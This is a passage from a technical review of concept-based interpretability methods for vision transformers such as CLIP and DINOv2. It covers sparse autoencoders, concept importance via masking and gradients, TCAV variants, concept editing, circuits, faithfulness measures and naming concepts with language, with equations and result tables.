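In small-scale experiments, both changes were necessary. The ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and the wider output didn't help without it. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and TopK during pretraining, and both did worse than the ReLU. They suspect that these methods enforce sparsity too early, before the model has learned much, whereas with a ReLU sparsity develops gradually. To adjust the sparsity, they limited the temperature parameter that CLIP uses to sharpen its similarity scores, although they can't fully explain why this works.

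They then trained a Large model on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, for about six passes. Only 0.66% of the output entries were active on average, or about 365 per input. The sparse model did about as well as a dense one with the same training:

| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Classification without extra training, average of 6 data sets | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% |
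| Fine-grained classification, average of 6 data sets | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Classifying the contents of a marked box | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Sparsity didn't ruin the model, but it may not be the cause of the small gains. The wider projection adds 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains the improvement. They suggest that retrieval got worse because the sparse model focuses on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several things.

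Most of the model's features respond to both images and text, whereas most features in earlier SAEs on CLIP respond to only one. The features also score higher on an automatic measure of interpretability than those of two published SAEs for CLIP. There is no reconstruction error, because the sparse features are the model's output.

However, Sparse CLIP can't explain an existing model, so understanding OpenAI's CLIP or DINOv2 still requires an SAE or something similar. Training a Sparse CLIP model takes a full pretraining run, and the largest width that fit on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory was 72 times the original. Its features also describe the whole image, so unlike those of an SAE on patch tokens, they don't show even roughly where a concept appears.

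The method also doesn't ensure that two training runs learn the same features. Qin and colleagues looked at checkpoints from a single run of a slightly sparser version and found that some features changed completely during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

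## Measuring whether a concept affects the output

A dictionary can rebuild a model's activations accurately and still contain concepts that have no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore measure importance separately, by changing a concept and recording how the output changes.

For convolutional classifiers, researchers measured a concept's effect on the output either by taking a directional derivative, as in TCAV, or by removing the concept. ACE's tests paint the concept's image segments grey, while CRAFT's tests set the amount of the concept to zero. Both measure how far the prediction drops.

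Both approaches run into trouble when attention heads are redundant or when, as in DINOv2, there is no class logit.

### Redundant heads

Suppose two attention heads both detect dogs. Each outputs 1 when there is a dog in the picture, and the rest of the model needs only one of them, so the dog score is

$$y=\min(1,\;a+b)$$

With $a=b=1$, the score is 1. Removing the concept from either head alone leaves the score at 1, but removing it from both reduces it to 0. Neither head therefore seems to matter when tested separately, although together they determine the result. The derivatives don't reveal the effect either, because $y$ is flat around $a=b=1$ and both are zero.

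Kowal and colleagues dealt with this in VTCD by masking many concepts at once. Each VTCD concept belongs to one head, and masking it sets that head's features to zero at the positions the concept covers. They drew thousands of random sets of concepts from all layers and heads, each containing a high percentage of the total, and measured the model's performance with each set masked. If $P_0$ is the performance without masking and $P_k$ the performance with set $C^k$ masked, the importance of concept $i$ is

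$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(P_0-P_k)\,\mathbb{1}[\,i\in C^k\,]$$

They used 4,000 sets for most models and 8,000 for TCOW, the object tracker, whose scores took longer to settle.

If we add a third head that does nothing and mask each of the three with probability one half, the dog score falls only when the mask covers both dog heads. That happens half the time when the first dog head is masked, but only a quarter of the time when the idle head is. The formula gives 0.25 for each dog head and 0.125 for the idle one. The ranking is right, but the idle head doesn't get zero because the mask often covers it together with heads that matter. So the scores are good for ranking concepts but less good for judging how much each one contributes.

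CRAFT also varies many concepts together to compute its Sobol index, which would be exactly zero for the idle head. Kowal and colleagues compared their ranking with rankings from single removals, gradients and random order, but not with one from the Sobol index.

In their removal tests, random masking ranked concepts better than single removals or random order did on both TCOW and VideoMAE, the action classifier. A gradient method did about as well on TCOW and much worse on VideoMAE. The cleanest comparison keeps the concepts fixed (here, ones found with random crops) and changes only how they are ranked:

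| | TCOW, single removal | TCOW, random masking | VideoMAE, single removal | VideoMAE, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important removed first (lower is better) | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.240 | 0.157 |
| Least important removed first (higher is better) | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.607 |

The improvement is large for VideoMAE and slight for the tracker. Redundancy apparently distorts single removals much more in some transformers than in others.

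VideoMAE's average performance over ten action classes rose as up to 70% of the least important concepts were removed. Kowal and colleagues then tested pruning on six classes in which something spills, such as pouring until the container overflows. They ranked whole heads on the training videos and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Removing 33% of the heads raised accuracy on new videos from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. With half of the heads removed, accuracy was 37.8%.

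This shows that the ranking can identify heads that a narrow task doesn't need. It's weaker evidence about the full model, since a head that helps to recognise other actions may only hurt performance on this task. Kowal and colleagues also don't report the effect of deleting the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Importance for a model without classes

In DINOv2, a concept matters only relative to an added head. If that head is linear, the importance follows from a little algebra. Let $W$ hold the head's weights, one row per output, so that the outputs for the tokens $A$ are $Y=AW^{\mathsf T}$, leaving out a constant. Substituting the dictionary's approximation $A\approx ZD$ (codes times atoms) gives

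$$Y\approx (ZD)W^{\mathsf T}=Z\,(DW^{\mathsf T})$$

The entry of $DW^{\mathsf T}$ for concept $j$ and output $c$ is the dot product $d_j\cdot w_c$, which is how much one unit of the concept raises that output. A token containing an amount $z_j$ of the concept therefore contributes $z_j\,(d_j\cdot w_c)$. Averaged over the data, the importance is

$$I_{jc}=\mathbb{E}[z_j]\,(d_j\cdot w_c)$$

Fel and colleagues write this for all concepts together as $\mathbb{E}(Z)DW^{\mathsf T}$. The sum over concepts equals the average output, except for the constant term and the part of the tokens that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

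Which concept ranks as more important can depend on the images used for the average. Suppose that in rabbit photographs the concept "long ears" has an average amount of 0.1 and a dot product of 5 with the rabbit weights, while "grass" has 0.8 and 0.25. Multiplying these gives an importance of 0.5 for long ears and 0.2 for grass. Over all of ImageNet, long ears are rare and their average might be 0.001, against 0.2 for grass. With the same head and dictionary, the importance is then 0.005 for long ears and 0.05 for grass, so grass ranks higher.

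Fel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for a linear output, this score is optimal under the standard faithfulness tests. Concepts can't interact in a linear head, so deleting concept $j$ lowers the output by exactly $z_j\,(d_j\cdot w_c)$, regardless of which other concepts are missing. Derivatives and deletions therefore agree, and the problem with the two dog heads can't arise. But the theorem covers only the last step, from the final tokens to the linear head, so the attention heads inside DINOv2 may still be as redundant.

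Fel and colleagues then compared heads for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation, using the same 32,000 DINOv2 concepts. The classification head used the most concepts and the depth head the fewest, and the three heads often had few concepts in common. The top concepts for classification included objects and their parts as well as the "Elsewhere" concepts.

For segmentation, all 50 of the most important concepts fired along outlines, such as the edges of animal ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered the images to suppress one kind of cue at a time and observed how the 100 most important concepts responded. Most fell into three groups: those that responded to converging lines, those that responded to shadows and soft changes in lighting, and those that responded to places where fine texture gives way to smooth areas.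 Some responded to a mixture of these cues. DINOv2 was never trained on depth, so it must have learned the cues from flat images alone.

Classification may use more concepts than depth estimation because its head has more outputs, rather than because recognising objects requires more concepts. A linear head's output doesn't change along any direction perpendicular to all of its weight vectors, and a head for 1,000 classes has far more weight vectors than the other two. Fel and colleagues themselves suggest this explanation. A fairer comparison would use heads with equal numbers of outputs, for instance by restricting classification to a few classes.

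### TCAV on a transformer

To use TCAV on a transformer, one must choose which tokens the concept vector describes. In convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues flattened the whole layer (width by height by channels) into one vector. Flattening a layer of a Base-size vision transformer, with 197 tokens of 768 entries each, gives 151,296 numbers, which is a lot to fit with about a hundred photographs. Flattening also ties the concept to particular positions. The alternatives are to use only the CLS token, average the patch tokens, or treat each token as a separate example.

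The user must also choose which output to differentiate: a class logit, CLIP's similarity score for a caption, or the output of an added head. Some combinations of output and layer give useless results. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, patch tokens after the last layer can't affect the logit, so its derivatives with respect to them are exactly zero. If a linear head takes as input the same activations in which the concept vector lies, the derivative is $v\cdot w_c$ for every image. Its sign is then the same for all images, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. TCAV with a linear head on DINOv2 therefore gives graded scores only at earlier layers. Attention isn't the cause, since the same thing happens after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50.

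Few researchers have tested TCAV directly on vision transformers. The most developed attempt is T-TCAV, by Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*. They train one concept vector $v$ on the individual tokens and compute the class logit's gradient $g_i$ for each token $i$. They then weight each token by $\bar a_i$, the attention that the CLS token gives it in that layer, averaged over heads:

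$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,(g_i\cdot v)$$

The final score is the share of a class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive, as in ordinary TCAV.

The weights are a response to a pattern Eggen and colleagues observed in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Sensitivity to a concept varied widely across tokens in early layers but was much more even in later ones, probably because attention had spread the concept's information across the image. The CLS token's attention changed in the opposite direction, from nearly uniform to concentrated on a few tokens. Weighting by this attention therefore restores some selectivity in the later layers.

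The attention weights have two likely drawbacks, and Eggen and colleagues measured neither. The gradient already reflects how strongly this layer and later ones use each token, so the weights count some of that attention twice. In models with outlier tokens, the weights may also be misleading in the same way as PACE's. Eggen and colleagues followed Kim and colleagues' protocol, with 120 photographs per concept, 200 per class and 50 concept vectors, and left new quality measures to later work. It's therefore unclear whether T-TCAV is more accurate than plain TCAV.

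The other tests are smaller. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a preliminary test on a fine-tuned Base-size transformer, where TCAV scores depended on an object's location, but much less than in ResNet50. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies a variant called Robust TCAV to a small transformer that predicts whether a species is present. This variant replaces the classifier's boundary with the difference between the average concept activation and the average random one. There is no known right answer to check these scores against.

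Some of TCAV's weaknesses are unrelated to transformers. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that counting only the signs of sensitivities can make the score vary a lot, because a small change in the concept vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) used artificial bird pictures with a known true concept direction, and found that vectors taken from a classifier's boundary gave noisy sensitivities and worse scores. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the concept "dog" scored high for ImageNet's dog classes and near 50% for most others, as it should, but scores depended heavily on the layer.

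### Editing a single concept

A more basic objection from Stevens and colleagues is that TCAV finds correlations and can't show that a concept drives the model's decisions. The objection is right about the concept vector, which comes from a correlation between photographs and activations. But the derivative is a property of the model itself and predicts the effect of a very small edit. TCAV doesn't make an actual edit of a realistic size.

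Stevens and colleagues make such edits with an SAE. They encode a token $x$ into its code $z$, change one entry to get $z'$, and decode. They also add back the part of the token that the SAE failed to rebuild, so the edited token is

$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}\,(z'-z)$$

Only the chosen concept changes, and the SAE's reconstruction error can't be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The rest of the model then runs on $x'$.

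In one example, a classifier on top of CLIP labelled a photograph as a blue jay. Turning down a "blue feathers" concept in layer 11 changed the label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear segmentation head on DINOv2 that scored 35.1 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. When they suppressed a "sand" concept in every patch of a beach scene, the head relabelled the sand as earth or water and left the other regions mostly unchanged.

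These single edits work even though VTCD's single removals mostly didn't, probably because of where they are made. VTCD removes a concept from one head, whereas Stevens and colleagues edit the residual stream, which holds the sum of all earlier heads' outputs. In the dog example, this means reducing $a+b$ instead of $a$. An edit in layer 11 of 12 also leaves only one layer in which the model could recover the concept from other evidence.

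Each example is convincing, but Stevens and colleagues picked the concepts by hand and don't report how often an edit has the intended effect. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured something close to that on newer models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They scale one SAE concept up or down in the patches where it is strongest, then use a separately trained decoder to turn the edited patch tokens back into an image. In one case involving a bird's tail, the strongest examples didn't show whether the concept stood for pale feathers, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Scaling the concept up made the tail whiter, which showed that it stood for pale feathers.

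To check that such pictures carry information, Gu and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.6-Terra various kinds of evidence about a concept and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and edited pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
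| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding edited pictures to the strongest and weakest examples improved results by at most 1.8 points in seven of eight combinations of model and data set. Simply adding the weakest examples helped more and requires far fewer resources.

Gu and colleagues checked whether a concept's activation moved in the intended direction after an edit. It did so only 64.4% of the time for patch concepts, not far above the 50% expected from random movement, and 87.0% of the time for concepts in the CLS token. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the edits work differently. To change a CLS concept, Gu and colleagues follow its gradient back to the patches and change many patch concepts at once, so the edit is designed to move its target. A patch edit just rescales one concept. Gu and colleagues attribute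 the failures to current SAEs and image decoders, but their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

Combining patch concepts also worked better than following the raw gradient. For 128 CLS concepts in DINOv3, edits along the raw gradient soon ruined the image, while a combination of more than 32 patch concepts allowed much stronger edits and disturbed other CLS concepts less. In one case Gu and colleagues examined, the most influential patch concept was an "Elsewhere" concept, which suggests that such concepts aren't unique to DINOv2.

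### Following concepts through the layers

Editing a concept near the output can show that it matters, but not where it came from. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces concepts back through the layers, using an SAE for every layer of three models: a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. The method links concepts in neighbouring layers into a circuit, a small network of concepts meant to explain one prediction. It starts with the last-layer concepts that most affect the class logit, then picks the concepts in the previous layer that most affect those, and repeats this back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised model's circuit begins with a concept for green, adds round shapes around layer 6, and reaches a concept for Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

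Measuring every link by removal would take too long, so the method multiplies gradients by how far each concept is from its median value. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and the method corrects them by cutting and rescaling some of the paths they flow back through. To score a circuit $C$, it compares the class signal $m$ (the class logit minus the average logit) with the signal from the full model $G$ and from an empty circuit:

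$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The results below are averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE concepts | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Single neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE concepts, plain gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
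| SAE concepts, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The correction helps all three models, including the one trained on labels, so gradients can be noisy even without unusual pretraining. It helps CLIP most, by 30 points. Noisy gradients are a problem for TCAV and T-TCAV, which both use gradients without correcting them.

A high faithfulness score means that the circuit is enough to produce most of the class signal, but not that the links between its concepts are right. Removing a circuit's concepts in one layer reduced the activation of its concepts in later layers by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% in random circuits. The links are better than chance, but much of the later concepts' activation evidently comes from something other than the removed concepts.

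The best evidence that the circuits are useful is that they can help reduce a model's reliance on misleading features. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the supervised transformer had learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. The circuit for a single photograph contained a graffiti concept. Removing concepts like this for seven classes with known shortcuts made the model better at distinguishing real members of the class from pictures containing only the misleading feature. Its score on this test, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all of a class's training images scored 0.917.

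### Explanations that don't add up

Removal tests also have a weakness, because almost any large deletion breaks the model. In tests on the same circuits, removing a good circuit destroyed more than 99% of the class signal in all three models, but removing random concepts also destroyed between 78% and 90%.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that such tests are unreliable in general. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, or may disturb other concepts. It can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and a model's behaviour on those is poor evidence of its normal behaviour. VTCD's scores are open to this objection too, because they come from masking a large share of the model at once.

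Their alternative deletes nothing. It asks whether a person could add up the explanation and arrive at the model's output. For each class $c$, it multiplies the amount $p_k$ of each concept by the importance $\alpha_{ck}$ that the explanation assigns to it, and sums:

$$\hat y_c=\sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,p_k$$

It then compares $\hat y$ with the model's real logits, and the resulting probabilities with the real ones. For an SAE and a linear head, setting the importance to $d_k\cdot w_c$ gives the same sum as the derivation for DINOv2.

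Kumar and Ahuja first tested their measure and two older ones on three explanations of known quality, and only the new measure ranked them correctly. The first explanation was perfect because it used the weights of the network's own last layer. The second had randomised importances, and the third had randomised concepts as well. ICE's measure, which checks predictions from rebuilt activations, gave 100% to both of the first two. It is still a sound test of a dictionary, but it can't detect wrong importances because it never uses them. The measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, can even rank the fully random explanation above better ones, because it trains a small network that can make up for bad concepts.

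They then tested seven methods on a ResNet50, with five concepts per class. The probability error is 0 for a perfect explanation and 1 at worst:

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
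| Fully random | 0.883 | 1.3% |

By this measure CRAFT is hardly better than a random explanation, even though it usually gets the top class right. That judgment seems too harsh, because CRAFT finds concepts from images of one class and was not designed to reproduce the logits of all the others, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge when they explain the result. Its Sobol indices are also shares of variance, which have no sign and aren't in the units of a logit, so there is no reason for them to add up to one. The result is better read as a warning that users may well mistake a list of importances for a list of contributions.

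The study provides little evidence about transformers. It tested only one, a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, and most of the methods couldn't run on it. ICE and CRAFT failed because of its negative activations. The SAE's sums differed from the model's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The measure also works only at the final layer, where the output is a linear function of the activations. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on CLIP or DINOv2. PACE ran a similar test, predicting a transformer's label from concept amounts, but it trained a new classifier to add them up.

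### Building the concepts into the model

One can avoid the problem by changing the model so that its concepts add up by construction. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this with two changes to an image classifier. They place an SAE inside the network and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers, so whatever the SAE misses can't influence the output. And they use networks built from B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and in which each unit computes

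$$f_j(x)=(\hat w_j\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat w_j,x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat w_j$ is a weight vector of length 1, and the second factor shrinks the response when the input points in a different direction from $\hat w_j$. For any given input, that factor is a number, so the layer multiplies the input by a matrix that depends on that input. A stack of such layers does the same. The class logit is therefore an exact sum of one contribution per concept, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit.

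The method works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, with dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts shared by all classes. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without an SAE. When a network misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, the contributions showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and bare limbs had supported both classes.

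Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ordered concepts by contribution than by Sobol index or gradient, especially at earlier layers. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts contribute to every decision. Ordering by contribution still worked best when those concepts were protected from deletion. This test has the weaknesses that Kumar and Ahuja describe, but here it supports an accounting that is already exact.

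Exact contributions still don't establish what would happen without a concept, because the matrix depends on the input and removing one concept changes how much the others contribute. With the two dog heads, each could fairly receive 0.5 of the score, even though deleting either one would leave the score unchanged. FaCT also explains only models built this way. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from B-cos networks trained on ImageNet labels, so explaining an existing CLIP or DINOv3 model still means relying on edits and added heads.

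## Naming concepts with language

An SAE trained on DINOv2 produces thousands of unnamed vectors. In older methods, people supplied the names by outlining objects, choosing example photographs or inspecting the results. None of these approaches is practical for a dictionary with 32,000 atoms.

CLIP makes concepts easier to name because it maps images and captions into the same vector space. If a concept is a vector in that space, one can compare it with the vectors of thousands of words and pick the word with the highest cosine similarity. Adding a candidate name takes one pass through the text network rather than a new set of annotated images.

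### Matching a unit's responses to words

The unit to be named doesn't even have to lie in CLIP's space. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name the neurons or channels of any vision network by comparing their responses with CLIP's on the same pictures:

1. Run a set of unlabelled images and a list of words through CLIP, and record how well each image matches each word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record the unit's average activation on each.
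3. Choose the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations.

The third step depends heavily on what counts as a good fit. Cosine similarity gives too much weight to images on which the unit is barely active. Oikarinen and Weng look instead at the set $B$ of images where the unit is strongest, and score each word $t$ by

$$\text{score}(t)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The first term is high if CLIP rates the word as a good fit for all of these images. The second penalises words that also fit the strongest images of other units, so that a word like "photo" isn't chosen every time. The final version uses the top 100 images, with slightly decreasing weights.

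They tested this on the output units of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit's correct name is its class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, cosine similarity picked the correct one for 15.9% of the units, and the soft version of the score did so for 95.0%. On a scene classifier, the method was right 58% of the time, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which uses hand-drawn labels. Hidden units have no official correct name. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the description was a good match for 65.5%.

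The method can even name things that are missing from the test images. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, contains no dogs or birds, but with these images the method still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Apparently CLIP and the classifier rank images similarly by how much they resemble a heron, for example, even when the images show other things, such as dolphins and dinosaurs.

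The evidence for the name is indirect, because it is a correlation between two models, and averaging over positions discards the location of the response. Oikarinen and Weng report that the method sometimes gives a unit too abstract a name, and they expect it to do badly where CLIP does, for example on astronomical images. The labels that Dorszewski and colleagues gave to neurons in four transformers come from this kind of matching, so the same cautions apply.

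### An image as a sum of words

One can also skip the units and describe the image vector itself. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, fix the dictionary in advance. It holds 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images with captions. With the word vectors as the columns of $C$, they approximate the image vector $z$ by solving

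$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The penalty leaves most images with 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight on a word like "tiger" would be hard to interpret.

There is an obstacle, known as the modality gap: CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space. Suppose the vectors are

$$\text{dog photo}=(3,0,1),\quad \text{cat photo}=(3,0,-1),\quad \text{"dog"}=(0,3,1),\quad \text{"cat"}=(0,3,-1)$$

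The dog photo has a cosine of 0.8 with the cat photo, 0.1 with "dog" and −0.1 with "cat". CLIP still classifies it correctly, since it picks the word with the highest cosine. But the best weighted sum of the two words, with non-negative weights, accounts for only 1% of the photo's squared length. If we subtract the average photo from the photos and the average word from the words, the dog photo and "dog" both become $(0,0,1)$.

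Bhalla and colleagues do the same with real averages, and skipping this step worsened their results on all three measures. The resulting descriptions can expose quirks of a data set. "Lilac flowers" appeared in the descriptions of ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation photographs of that class contain purple flowers. One can also edit the descriptions. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of faces cut the accuracy of recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, but the accuracy of recognising gender only from 97% to 96%.

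The sums preserve much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but they often reconstruct the original vectors no better than sums of random vectors do. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP that is unrelated to meaning. The word list probably also contributes. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the list raised accuracy significantly.

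Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, doubt that a sum of words can fully rebuild an image vector. They argue that image and text vectors differ in their geometry, and not just in their averages. Their method, GRACE, therefore aims only to preserve the relations between images. It starts from the cosine between the image and each word, adjusts these values with a small neural network, and turns them into weights $w$ that sum to one. With the word vectors now as the rows of $C$, the rebuilt image vector is

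$$\tilde z=w^{\mathsf T}CQ$$

$Q$ is a learned matrix that rotates or reflects the word vectors without changing the angles between them. GRACE is trained to make each rebuilt vector closest to its own original, and any two rebuilt vectors as similar as their originals. Other terms in the training objective favour using few words and giving similar words to samples of the same category. SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every image, whereas GRACE learns a single mapping and applies it to new data.

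With a Base-size CLIP, GRACE did better than SpLiCE on ImageNet, though a good deal of information was still lost:

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with CLIP's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% |

EXPLAIN-R, an earlier method that takes its evidence from a captioning model, was more accurate here but agreed less with CLIP. Agreement matters more for an explanation, and about four in ten predictions change when words replace the original vector. The comparison with SpLiCE also isn't quite fair, because Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet with words from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used its general list and no training. On photographs of flowers, which neither GRACE nor EXPLAIN-R had trained on, GRACE scored 32.1% and EXPLAIN-R 15.5%, compared with 63.4% for CLIP.

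Peirone and colleagues used GRACE's weights to estimate how similar two videos are. These estimates matched human ratings more closely (a correlation of 0.563) than estimates from SpLiCE's weights (0.509) or the original model's scores (0.517).

In the same test, cutting the vocabulary from 2,139 words to 343 reduced the correlation to 0.514, and cutting it to 79 reduced it to 0.421. A list of 414 words from the language model GPT-5.4 reached 0.523, so a usable vocabulary takes little human effort. Peirone and colleagues conclude that the list can be much shorter without much loss, which seems fair for 343 words but not for 79.

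GRACE's adjusting network takes the whole image vector as input, so it could raise a word's weight for reasons unrelated to the thing the word names. The objective would reward this if it helped tell images apart.

### What an attention head writes

A description of the final vector doesn't show which part of the model contributed each concept. We can find this out in a vision transformer because each head adds its output to the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write CLIP's image vector as a sum of the direct contributions of all the model's parts. After CLIP's final projection, each contribution lies in the space shared by images and text, so it can be compared with text.

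Most of the parts had little direct effect. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and almost all the rest of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in the Large model.

The TextSpan algorithm describes an attention head using a pool of sentences written by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from both the outputs and the other sentences, and repeats. Some heads clearly specialise, for example in colours, shapes, letters or places. The sentences chosen for one head include "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", so it seems to deal with counting.

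Knowing these roles can help correct a model's errors. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto the wrong backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. They removed heads associated with the misleading backgrounds, which raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%.

Removing a head also removes everything else it does. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look inside the heads, and do so without any images. A head multiplies each token it reads by a fixed matrix, which they split by singular value decomposition:

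$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $U$ is a direction the head reads, the matching column of $V$ is the direction it writes in response, and the corresponding entry in $\Sigma$ is the strength of the link. This gives 64 directions per head, or 4,096 for the last four layers of the Large model.

To name a direction, the method repeatedly adds the term that best fits the part of the direction not yet explained by the earlier terms, with a bonus for terms related to those already chosen. Without the bonus, the terms reconstruct the direction more accurately but are less closely related. For one direction in layer 20, the terms are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". These all describe pairs, which would not have been clear from the single nearest term.

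On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues deleted the directions whose words related to backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 45.1%. They also reran the removal of whole heads with TextSpan, setting the heads' outputs to zero, and got 68.0%. Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 73% for their own version, so it's doubtful that deleting individual directions improves accuracy more than removing whole heads.

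Other edits had less effect. Suppressing directions for nudity and violence raised the share of unsafe text queries that retrieved safe images only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A head's weights show what it can write, but how much it writes on a given image also depends on the attention and the tokens. Both studies also focus on heads' direct contributions to the output, which leaves out their influence on later layers.

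### Finding concepts before naming them

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on named concepts, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and then computes a weighted sum of those scores for each class. Researchers used to choose the concepts first, often by asking a language model what distinguishes the classes, but the vision model may not be able to detect the concepts chosen this way.

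Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train an SAE on CLIP's image vectors without labels, so the concepts are ones the model already represents. Then they give atom $d_j$ the word from the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ whose text vector $T(v)$ is closest:

$$\text{name}_j=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\big(d_j,T(v)\big)$$

Finally, they train a sparse linear classifier on the SAE's codes. They use the same named concepts for every task and change only the classifier. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this approach with SpLiCE, whose dictionary is fixed.

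The main naming experiments used a version of CLIP whose image network is a ResNet50, which is convolutional. Direct naming therefore depends on training with captions, not on using a transformer as the image network.

With a Base-size transformer, the bottleneck classified 79.5% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 80.2% for a linear probe on CLIP's ordinary output. The names are less dependable, because the rule returns a word even if nothing in the vocabulary fits. In a user study by Rao and colleagues, concepts with a lower cosine similarity to their word made less sense to people, so a low similarity is a useful warning sign.

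These concepts describe whole images. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to patches, which is difficult in CLIP because, as Schaffer and colleagues found, background patches often match an object's name best. CFM takes the value vectors from the last attention layer, which keep more local detail than the usual patch tokens, and averages them over patches that the original DINO model represents similarly. A small convolutional layer, trained on 1,000 images, predicts these similarities so that DINO doesn't have to run each time. The averaged vectors go into a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 atoms, of which an average of 12 are active per patch.

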